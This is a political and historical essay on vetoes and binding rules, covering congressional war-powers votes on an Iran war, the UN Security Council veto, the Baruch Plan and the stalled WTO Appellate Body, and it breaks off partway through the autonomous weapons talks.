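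The vote may still have had some legal effect. Presidents' lawyers often argue that Congress accepted past wars by failing to object, and Anderson points out that this argument is hard to make about a war that both houses have voted to end. Some judges have suggested that they would be more willing to hear a case if Congress and the president were openly deadlocked. In July Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, proposed that the House sue Trump. In September an advocacy group sued on behalf of members with relatives in Iran, as Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* reported. Courts dismissed similar cases over Kosovo and Libya without deciding whether the wars were lawful.

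The House passed further resolutions in July and September, the September one by 220 votes to 204. The Senate rejected one of the House's resolutions on 24 September by 50 votes to 49. Cassidy opposed it, while Thom Tillis of North Carolina joined the three Republicans who still supported withdrawal.

Republicans then lost heavily in the 3 November elections, and many voters named the war among their main concerns. On 19 November the resolution failed again in the Senate, by a slightly larger margin, 48 to 51. One Democrat was away recovering from a stroke, and Tillis had changed sides. He told CBS News (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*) that the resolution would not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress", and that he had already made that statement.

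### The Tenure of Office Act

Congress had much less trouble overriding Andrew Johnson, who became president after Abraham Lincoln's assassination in 1865. Johnson was a Democrat from Tennessee who had run for vice-president alongside Lincoln, a Republican, as a gesture of wartime unity. He soon quarrelled with Lincoln's party over how to treat the defeated South. The Republicans held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, partly because most of the former Confederate states had no representatives in Congress.

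The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for senior appointments but does not mention dismissals. The Tenure of Office Act of 1867 extended this requirement to dismissals. Republicans wanted to protect officials who supported their policies, above all Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, whose department ran the military occupation of the South. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the bill on 2 March, arguing that the Constitution let presidents dismiss their own officials. Both houses overrode him the same day, the Senate by 35 votes to 11 and the House by more than three to one.

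Johnson dismissed Stanton anyway in February 1868, and the House impeached him three days later. Unlike later presidents who stretched the meaning of "hostilities", he had openly defied a law whose meaning seemed fairly clear. There was some doubt, though, about whether it protected Stanton, because one clause covered cabinet members only during the term of the president who had appointed them, and Lincoln had appointed Stanton. In May the Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict, one vote short of two-thirds, with seven Republicans voting to acquit. Congress failed to remove Johnson even though he had almost no allies left, whereas Norway's parliament would later weaken its king by removing his ministers.

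Congress relaxed the Act in 1869, a month after Ulysses Grant, a Republican, took office, and repealed it in 1887 after a dispute between the Senate and the Democratic president Grover Cleveland. In 1926 the Supreme Court said that the Act had been unconstitutional.

Passing the Act had taken two-thirds of both houses, but repealing it took only simple majorities, because Cleveland was happy to sign the repeal. Because of the veto, Congress usually needs two-thirds of both houses to tighten any limit on the president's office, but only simple majorities to loosen it. Over many decades this should favour presidents, even though no single president stays for long. But repeal is not automatic. Presidents of both parties have complained about the War Powers Resolution, yet Congress has kept it for more than fifty years.

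### Party loyalty and the two-thirds rule

Trump did not need his veto to defeat most of the measures to end US involvement in the Iran war. By 24 September, the Senate had voted on such measures 14 times in 2026 and approved two, and the House had voted six times and approved three, according to Scripps News. Including the Senate's November vote, 16 of 21 attempts failed to win a simple majority. Nearly all Republicans supported Trump each time. In November, Republican senators voted 50 to 3 against withdrawal, while Democrats and their allied independents voted 45 to 1 for it, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

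The veto may have contributed to some of those failures too. A senator who expects the president to veto a resolution, or to ignore it, has little reason to anger him by supporting it. Tillis gave almost this reason in November. Other members may vote for a resolution only because they know it will have no effect. We therefore cannot infer from the vote counts how Congress would have voted if a simple majority could have ended the war.

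Fear of Trump does not fully explain the Republican votes. Cassidy had already lost his primary in May to a Trump-backed candidate, and Tillis was retiring, yet both voted against withdrawal in November. They may have thought that the war was right, or that other methods would work better. In January 2026 the Senate had tied on a resolution about Venezuela, and Vance defeated it with his casting vote as vice president, which also made a veto unnecessary.

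Party loyalty was much weaker in 1973. About 46 per cent of the House Republicans who voted on the War Powers Resolution voted to override Nixon's veto. In March 2019, only 14 of 195 House Republicans, or 7 per cent, voted to override Trump's veto on the border emergency. The threshold was two-thirds both times. The comparison is imperfect because the 1973 law limited all future presidents, while a vote on the border emergency directly rebuked the sitting one. But if 46 per cent of House Republicans had opposed Trump in 2019, the House would have overridden him easily.

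The veto still matters when a president has the support of more than a third of at least one house but a majority in neither. Trump was in that position in 2019 and 2020, when majorities in both houses voted against him and his vetoes kept the emergency and the military operations legal. A president with majority support in either house does not need the veto, since Congress cannot pass anything that he and his party oppose. If he has the support of less than a third of both houses, as Johnson did, he cannot use it to stop a united opposition.

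Trump will probably be in that position again from January 2027. Democrats have won 56 seats in the Senate and are on course for 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. In 1973 they also had 56 senators, but fewer representatives. To override Trump, a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. Twenty-five Republican senators voted to override Nixon, but only three opposed Trump in November, and one of them, Susan Collins, has lost her seat. If both houses vote to end the war and Trump vetoes the resolution, the veto will have let him continue a policy after he lost the majority that protected it. That would be stronger evidence of entrenchment than anything that happened in 2026.

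Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects the new majority to look for bills that Trump needs, since he can veto any bill that deals only with the war. Funding bills are the obvious choice. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November, and a president cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not provided. Either house can refuse new money by a simple majority. Congress stopped the bombing of Cambodia by withholding money after it failed to override Nixon's veto. Democrats would still need some Republican votes to pass a funding bill with limits on the war in the Senate. Trump could veto that bill, but the veto would block the money as well as the limits.

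## Will powerful states accept binding rules without a veto?

A state can refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw from it later, whereas an American president who dislikes a law cannot leave the country's legal system. Powerful states therefore say they will not join without a veto. They add that rules would be of little use if they left out the strongest states. Smaller states have often suspected that the strong ones would join even without a veto.

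A powerful state has a reason to demand a veto whether or not it would join an organisation without one. Suppose that membership brings it a benefit of 10, and that losing a vote on a vital matter would do it harm of 30. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of losing such a vote, membership without a veto is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so it would join. A veto would raise the value to 10, so it will ask for one and claim that it would otherwise stay out. If the chance is 50 per cent, membership without a veto is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and the claim is true. The demand alone is therefore little evidence that the state would stay out. Better evidence comes from what powerful states did without a veto, what their officials thought in private, and which demands they dropped.

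### The League of Nations and Manchuria

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, gave its members a veto over most decisions. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, its Council and Assembly needed the agreement of every member present, except on procedural questions, which a majority could settle. Under Article 15, the parties to a dispute that might lead to war could not block a Council report if all the other Council members agreed to it. League members promised not to go to war with a party that followed the recommendations in such a report.

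The League's court applied the same principle in 1925, when Britain and Turkey disagreed about Turkey's border with Iraq. It advised that the Council had to be unanimous but should not count the votes of Britain and Turkey, because no one can be judge in his own suit. Turkey at first refused to accept the Council's decision but agreed to the border in a treaty the following year.

Japan, a stronger opponent, had a permanent seat on the Council when its army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. China appealed under Article 11, which let the Council take up any threat of war but also let the parties vote. On 24 October thirteen members voted to tell Japan to withdraw its troops by 16 November. Japan alone voted against the resolution, so it failed. In December Japan agreed to a commission of inquiry, while its army continued to advance.

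China then invoked Article 15 and had the dispute moved to the Assembly. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report that upheld China's sovereignty over Manchuria and rejected the state that Japan had set up there. Forty-two members voted for it, Siam abstained, and Japan voted against it, but Japan's vote did not count. The Japanese delegates walked out, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

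Japan kept its troops in Manchuria both when it had a veto and when it did not, as people who doubt that vetoes make a difference would expect. But the League never tested whether it could make Japan comply, because its members imposed no economic sanctions. They held back partly because the United States, a major trading partner of Japan, was not a member and might have kept trading.

The United States had stayed out of the League although the unanimity rule would have given it a veto in most cases. Even if American participation required a veto, a veto was not enough to secure it. President Woodrow Wilson told senators in August 1919 that the Council could not advise the country to go to war without an American vote in favour. Many senators still feared that the League would draw the United States into foreign wars, and Wilson would not accept the conditions they wanted to attach. In March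 1920 the Treaty of Versailles fell seven votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate.

### How the UN Charter protects the veto

In December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland, and the Soviets had no vote on the decision. When the wartime allies planned a new organisation in 1944, Soviet negotiators insisted that a great power keep its veto even in disputes it was party to. The British and Americans at first wanted parties to a dispute to abstain. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin agreed on a compromise at Yalta in February 1945, and it became Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter.

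The UN Security Council began with eleven members. Five were permanent (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, elected the other six. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members" for any decision that is not procedural, although in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. A party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, but not on decisions under Chapter VII, which allows the Council to order sanctions or authorise force. A permanent member therefore cannot veto the Council's advice to take its border dispute to court, but it can veto sanctions or the use of force against it for invading its neighbour.

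Each permanent member can also block changes to these rules. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones. Article 109 allows states to call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto the conference. But any changes the conference proposes need the same ratifications, so one permanent member can still block them.

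### What the great powers told the smaller states in 1945

Fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the smaller states that wanted to limit the veto, and they sent the great powers questions about how it would work. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China replied in a joint statement on 7 June, which France supported. They argued that the permanent members would have the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and that nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed. They pointed out that every member of the League's Council had held a veto, so the new rule made decisions easier. They also claimed a veto over the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural, which gave them some control over when the veto applied.

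Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, was blunter. He told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy as he spoke. An Australian amendment to remove the veto from peaceful settlement failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The committee then approved the great powers' voting rule by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

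American officials seem to have believed their own warning. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, quotes the historian Ruth Russell, who found that American experts tried at length to design a Council that could override at least one permanent member. They failed because the administration would not let the Council order American troops into action without American consent, and was sure that Congress would not either. This is better evidence than Connally's speech, because officials talking among themselves had no smaller states to impress. But their reason justifies a narrower veto than the one they obtained, since a state can keep the right to withhold its own troops without being able to stop other states from sending theirs.

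At San Francisco, Soviet negotiators wanted a veto even over whether the Council could discuss a dispute. The Americans refused, and Harry Hopkins, President Truman's envoy, took the matter to Stalin in Moscow. Stalin gave way on 6 June, and the Soviet Union joined the UN without this extra veto. At least one of the great powers' stated conditions for joining was therefore a bargaining position. The smaller states accepted the other conditions, so we don't know whether the great powers would have settled for less.

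### How the duty to abstain fell out of use

At first some permanent members abstained when they were parties to a dispute. In February 1946 Britain and France did not vote on a resolution about withdrawing their troops from Syria and Lebanon. In April 1947 Britain did not vote when the Council advised it and Albania to take their dispute about British warships struck by mines to the UN's International Court of Justice.

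The clause left room for argument about what counted as a dispute, who was a party to it, and whether the Council was acting under Chapter VI. In 1951 Egypt argued that Britain, France and the United States were parties to a dispute about Israeli shipping in the Suez Canal, but they voted anyway. Argentina, which was not a permanent member, is usually cited as the last member to abstain under the clause, in 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Since then, members have mostly avoided saying which chapter a resolution falls under. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by eleven members, that condemned its invasion of Ukraine.

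Other members could have challenged such votes, but the permanent members had a reason not to, because each might one day want to vote in its own case. In Weingast's model, too, a rule is hard to enforce when people cannot easily recognise a breach. The permanent members were best placed to enforce this rule, but they also gained from leaving it vague.

Some permanent members of the UN Security Council have accepted binding decisions by the International Court of Justice, where they have no veto, but most later withdrew. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States gave a general acceptance in 1946, but the Connally amendment excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States". France ended its general acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests. The United States announced in 1985 that it was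 ending its acceptance, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels. When Nicaragua won the following year, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. Britain is now the only permanent member with a general acceptance, which also has exceptions.

### Changes that the permanent members accepted

By 1963 the UN had more than twice as many members as in 1945, many of them newly independent African and Asian states. That December the General Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Any of the five could have stopped the amendment by not ratifying it, but all had ratified it by the end of August 1965.

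The permanent members gave up some formal power when they ratified the amendment that enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. Before the amendment, a decision needed seven votes, so the six elected members could not pass one by themselves. A decision now needs nine votes, and the ten elected members can pass one alone if no permanent member vetoes it. The elected members did this in December 1973, on a resolution about a Middle East peace conference. The permanent members probably ratified the amendment because both sides in the Cold War wanted the support of new UN members and neither wanted to be blamed for blocking them. Their consent counts against the view that powerful states never give up formal power unless someone stronger makes them. But the amendment left each veto intact, and no amendment since has limited it.

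In 2022 smaller states secured a requirement, which needed no ratification, that the General Assembly meet within ten working days of any veto by a permanent member to debate it. The Assembly adopted the proposal, which came from Liechtenstein, without a vote two months after Russia's veto over Ukraine. Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored it. The debate can embarrass the member that cast the veto, but the Assembly cannot reverse the result, and both Russia and the United States have continued to cast vetoes.

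### Choosing a Secretary-General in 2026

The veto also covers appointments. The General Assembly appoints the UN Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which requires nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member. António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and by early December the Council had not agreed on a successor.

The Council tests candidates in secret polls before it votes formally. According to Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026), the Council devised these polls in the early 1980s, after vetoes blocked both leading candidates. Members mark each name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026) reported that the Council kept no official record of the first poll of 2026, on 30 July, and destroyed the ballots.

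In the sixth poll, on 16 October, the permanent members used red ballots for the first time, which let the others see how many of the five opposed each candidate but not which ones. None of the seven candidates had the support of all five, according to Boston 25 News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*. Late entrants did not solve the problem. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gave these results for the four leading candidates in the tenth poll, on 30 November:

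| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Eleven members supported Grynspan, two more than she needed, but two permanent members opposed her. A report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Совбез ООН зашел в тупик* (2026) ("The UN Security Council Has Reached a Dead End"), identified them as the United States and Russia. According to the report, Washington dislikes her plans to reform the World Bank and cancel poor countries' debts, while Moscow considers her too pro-Western. The ballots are secret, so this remains unconfirmed. If the report is right, two states that want opposite things from the job have together blocked her.

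The UN has not said what will happen if the post falls vacant, though ABC News reported that some diplomats expect a senior official to act as caretaker. A vacancy would hurt some permanent members more than others. The Trump administration has cut its funding for the UN and is leaving several UN agencies, so it can probably wait longer than governments that want a stronger organisation. The General Assembly's debate rule does not apply to a red ballot, because a red ballot is not a formal veto.

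### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a system to stop other countries from building them. Under this system, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

The General Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January that year, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada. At Soviet insistence, the Commission answered to the Council on security matters, so the veto would apply to its work. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee took technical advice from a board that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency.

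Their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March. Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards peaceful atomic energy, so inspectors would struggle to tell a power programme from a weapons programme. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while states carried out safer work under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a big advantage by seizing those on its territory.

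The report included no punishments. Wu recounts how one member of the group imagined a breach, in which the ruler of Ruritania, an invented country, sends soldiers to seize a plant and throws out the Authority's staff. He still needs about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile, the other countries go to war with conventional weapons and attack the plant first. Their security would come from this warning time, not from a Council vote. But the one-year estimate depended partly on a method of treating reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, and this method never became practical.

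Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He estimated the warning time at three months to a year and thought that too short, so he wanted punishment to be certain. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this as unworkable, but Truman approved it. On 14 June Baruch told the Commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, the Council could punish even a permanent member for making a bomb or seizing a plant.

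An American memorandum argued that the plan respected the principle of unanimity because states would join the treaty freely. Each would consent in advance to punishment for a breach, so the Council would not need its consent again after a breach occurred. This is a reasonable answer to those who value the bound party's consent, since it lets a state decide whether to accept the rule without letting it judge its own case.

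Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan on 19 June. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss supervision. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Council's veto would remain. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In July Gromyko said that abandoning unanimity among the permanent members might prove fatal, and he rejected the American proposals in whole and in part.

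The Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan and sent it to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch then resigned. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the Commission, which issued a second report in September but made no progress. In May 1948 the Commission declared an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving its reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the Assembly could not bind any state. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended in November.

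### Was the veto clause to blame?

Several of Baruch's American critics thought the veto was not worth fighting over. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued in 1946 that a veto in the Council would not matter once states had ratified the treaty, because if one of them broke it, the others could take whatever action they thought necessary, including war. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, agrees that the veto was strategically irrelevant. It argues that war was the only serious sanction against a great power, and that a Council vote would not decide whether states went to war.

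This argument is convincing about military strength but less so about law. The Charter forbids war except in self-defence or with the Council's authority, so a Soviet veto could have made a war against a violator look illegal, and the United States could have lost allies as a result. The American memorandum suggested that the treaty could define some early steps towards an atomic attack as an "armed attack", so that states could use their right of self-defence without asking the Council. If that was possible, Baruch could have given up the clause and kept most of the protection he wanted from it.

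The clause did matter to the Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes a Los Alamos historian who explains that the Soviets thought the United States had an unfair advantage in the Council. The votes of ten to none in the Commission and 40 to 6 in the Assembly suggest that they were right. In terms of the earlier example, the Soviets put their chance of losing a vital vote far above 20 per cent. The United States could remove the veto at little risk because it had so many allies, but in 1945, when it was designing the rules for its own troops, it had insisted on keeping one.

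The United States also kept a less visible veto. It would give up its bombs only at the end of a series of stages, and it never said exactly when. An early stage was a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have stopped after the survey and kept both their bombs and the Soviet secrets. Wallace compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Truman had written to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

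Inspection was at least as big an obstacle. Inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which would have made a surprise attack easier. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, and he had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

However, some evidence suggests that a powerful state might accept binding rules without a veto. According to Summerscales, the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had no veto clause. In 1947 they proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu quotes, thought that the Americans should have explored this offer because it would have moved the argument from the veto to the less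 sensitive question of the inspectors' powers. But the offer did not cover sanctions, and the Soviets' interest in the report did not commit them to opening their factories to inspectors.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it would have happened even without some of its causes. They are probably right about the veto clause. If Baruch had dropped it, the two sides would still have disagreed about inspectors and about who should disarm first. If he had kept it but solved those two problems, the clause might have become the main obstacle, though Wallace's argument suggests that the two sides could have found a way around it. Bechhoefer complained that the clause let the Soviets reject the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend a Charter principle that the United States had also wanted, instead of explaining why they would not admit inspectors.

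One failed negotiation cannot show that great powers will never accept enforcement without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the result might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945, or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. Historians also know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

Eleven years later both powers joined a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. It inspects atomic plants but does not own them, and no state has a veto on its governing board. The board can find by majority vote that a state has broken its inspection agreement, but for punishment it has to refer a serious breach to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. Most inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons. The five permanent members, which all have nuclear weapons, choose which of their own civilian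 plants to open to inspection.

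## What happens when a veto is removed or avoided?

For almost half a century, a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling against it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in 1948, limited the barriers that its members could raise against each other's goods. When one member complained about another, a panel of independent experts heard the case and wrote a report. The report had no legal force until the members, including the loser, adopted it by consensus.

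Governments that lost a GATT dispute could block the report against them, but most did not, and members eventually adopted about three-quarters of the reports. The legal scholar Robert Hudec studied 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the valid ones brought the complaining state at least part of what it wanted. A government that blocked a ruling risked having others block the next one it won. But in the 1980s the success rate fell to 81 per cent, as governments fought over farm subsidies and other policies they were unwilling to give up.

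### Giving up the veto in 1995

The United States won many of these cases and grew tired of European governments blocking the reports. It began to punish foreign trade barriers with tariffs, without waiting for GATT's approval. Other governments disliked this so much that they agreed to a deal in the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Every member gave up its veto over rulings and promised not to punish breaches without the WTO's permission.

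Since 1995, a World Trade Organization ruling has stood unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Members have never rejected one. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs against it, and members can again refuse only by consensus.

Powerful states accepted a WTO dispute system without vetoes, which sceptics about vetoes would not expect. Buchanan and Tullock's theory explains this better, because each government expected to be the complainant in some disputes and the defendant in others. The United States has filed 124 complaints and the European Union 114, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States has also faced more complaints than any other member.

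A dispute over bananas ran under both systems. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, gave bananas from former colonies better access to its market than Latin American bananas. GATT panels ruled against it in 1993 and 1994, and it blocked both reports. The United States and four Latin American countries complained again under the new WTO rules and won in 1997, and Europe could not block this ruling. Its changes did not satisfy the winners, so in 1999 the WTO let the United States put extra tariffs on $191 million of European goods a year. Losing the veto made Europe comply, but slowly. It agreed to a timetable for reform in 2001 and to a final settlement in 2009, twelve years after the ruling.

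The United States complied faster over steel. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled against them in November 2003. The EU prepared to tax $2.2 billion of American goods, some from states Bush needed to win in the next election. He lifted the tariffs within a month.

| | GATT, 1948–1994 | WTO, 1995–2019 | WTO since December 2019 |
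|---|---|---|---|
| Could the loser block a ruling? | Yes, by refusing to adopt it | No | Yes, by appealing to an empty court |
| Rulings adopted | About three-quarters | All | Only those that nobody appeals |
| Compliance | Nearly 90 per cent, but 81 per cent in the 1980s | 83 per cent in the first decade | No comparable figure |

The 83 per cent is an estimate by William Davey, a former head of the WTO's legal division. It suggests removing the veto hardly changed compliance, but the two periods are difficult to compare. Hudec counted partial victories and deals the parties made before a ruling, while Davey looked at how losers carried out rulings. Also, under GATT a government had little reason to bring a complaint that the other side was sure to block, so the most difficult disputes may be missing from Hudec's figures. If the WTO got about the same compliance in harder cases, removing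 the veto did help.

### How the United States got a veto back

A country that lost a case under the new system could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. The negotiators had removed the veto over rulings but kept one over the appointment of judges, which requires consensus. The United States came to regret the bargain as the judges ruled against many of its duties on cheap imports. It complained that they took too long, treated their own past rulings as binding precedent, and created obligations that members had never negotiated. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* lists a ruling for Brazil against American cotton subsidies among the US complaints.

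In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to a South Korean judge on the WTO Appellate Body. The Trump administration then blocked all appointments, which left only one judge by 11 December 2019, two short of the number needed to hear a case. The Biden administration did not reverse the policy (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*). Each month Colombia proposes, on behalf of 130 members, to start filling the seats, and the United States objects. It blocked the proposal for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

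Some trade lawyers argued that the other members could appoint judges by majority vote, since the WTO's founding agreement allows voting when consensus fails. But the rules on disputes require consensus, and the members never held such a vote. Doing so might have driven the United States out of the organisation.

The United States could have left the World Trade Organization at any time on six months' notice. The House of Representatives voted on withdrawal in 2000 and 2005, rejecting it by 363 to 56 and 338 to 86. Blocking appointments to the organization's Appellate Body suited the United States better, because it could escape rulings it disliked and still claim the market access that other members had promised it.

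This supports the sceptics' prediction that a strong party that loses one veto will find another. But the United States took more than twenty years to do so, and it relied on a rule that let a single member block the appointment of judges. If members had chosen judges by a two-thirds vote, the United States would have had to defy rulings openly or leave.

### Appeals to an empty court

Any member that loses a case can now veto the ruling by appealing it, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void." Members may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and without judges the appeal never ends. The loser therefore has no duty to comply, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

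On 30 January 2026, a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidises clean energy. Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO* that on 24 February the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time and appealed the ruling at the same meeting. The chair took adoption of the report off the agenda, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

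The EU has criticised the United States for years over the empty court, but it also appeals rulings to it. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body meeting*, EEAS (2025), records the EU's complaint in October 2025 that the WTO no longer guaranteed a binding result. The next month, the EU and Indonesia both appealed parts of a ruling on steel. The EU had also appealed a ruling against its duties on Indonesian biodiesel, and Third World Network reported that Indonesia rebuked it for this. In 2022, Indonesia itself appealed a ruling against its ban on nickel ore exports. When the United States restored its own veto, it also gave one back to every other government, including those that had wanted to keep the court.

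Some losing countries choose not to appeal into the void. In September 2026 the director of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, and said that many countries had chosen not to appeal so that rulings could take effect (Mail & Guardian). Lester wrote earlier, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, that losers appealed most panel reports. The United States itself let rulings stand in a dispute over its duties on Spanish olives. The EU was not satisfied with how it complied, and WTO members have since authorised the EU to retaliate (SUFE, *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*).

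The possibility of an appeal also affects bargaining. In April 2026 the United States supported a request from two parties to delay a decision on their panel report while they kept talking. The U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) notes that either party could still appeal before that decision. Because the loser can make the ruling worthless by appealing, the winner may settle for less. The position was similar under GATT before 1995.

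### The substitute court

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up their own appeal system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to take appeals against each other to arbitrators from a shared pool of ten. The arbitrators' award binds the parties without a vote by the WTO's members, so the United States cannot block it. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement reached 62 members, covering 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Its members include Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Mexico, but not the United States, India or Indonesia.

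The arrangement covers a dispute only if both sides are members. If members traded with outsiders in proportion to their size, trade between members would make up about 0.604 × 0.604, or 36 per cent, of world trade. This is a rough estimate, because the real share depends on who trades with whom.

The substitute works within these limits. In its first case, in 2022, arbitrators largely upheld the EU's complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries, and Colombia later changed its measures. The arrangement also prevents appeals into the void, because members have agreed not to file them against each other, but nobody counts the appeals prevented this way.

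Governments that expect to lose disputes have a reason to stay out of the interim mechanism. *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the WTO's director-general urged Indonesia to join. If Indonesia did, it could enforce future victories over the EU in cases like the one on biodiesel, but the EU could also enforce rulings like the one on nickel. The mechanism does not bind the United States, so China could not use it to save its victory over the American tax credits.

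WTO members have also tried to get around consensus when making new rules. From 1998 they agreed not to tax electronic transmissions such as software downloads and films, but the promise was temporary and had to be renewed repeatedly, so objectors could end it by withholding consensus. It lapsed on 30 March 2026 because members could not agree to renew it. By May, 60 of the 166 members had accepted a permanent ban on such taxes among themselves (Mail & Guardian).

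### The autonomous weapons talks

States that want new limits on weapons face the same choice between a forum that includes everybody and an agreement among only the states that are willing. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, lets its parties add protocols on particular weapons. Those adopted so far cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things, and the newest dates from 2003. The 128 parties decide by consensus.

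A new protocol would bind only the states that separately accepted it, so a government that disliked it could let it pass and stay out, as with any other treaty. Powerful states that block a protocol anyway presumably expect it to affect them even if they never join.

Since 2014 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Their 2021 review conference ended without agreement on new rules after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). The experts finished their report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) called it significantly watered down,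 although more states than ever supported negotiations.

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. Estimates of support for binding rules vary with what one counts:

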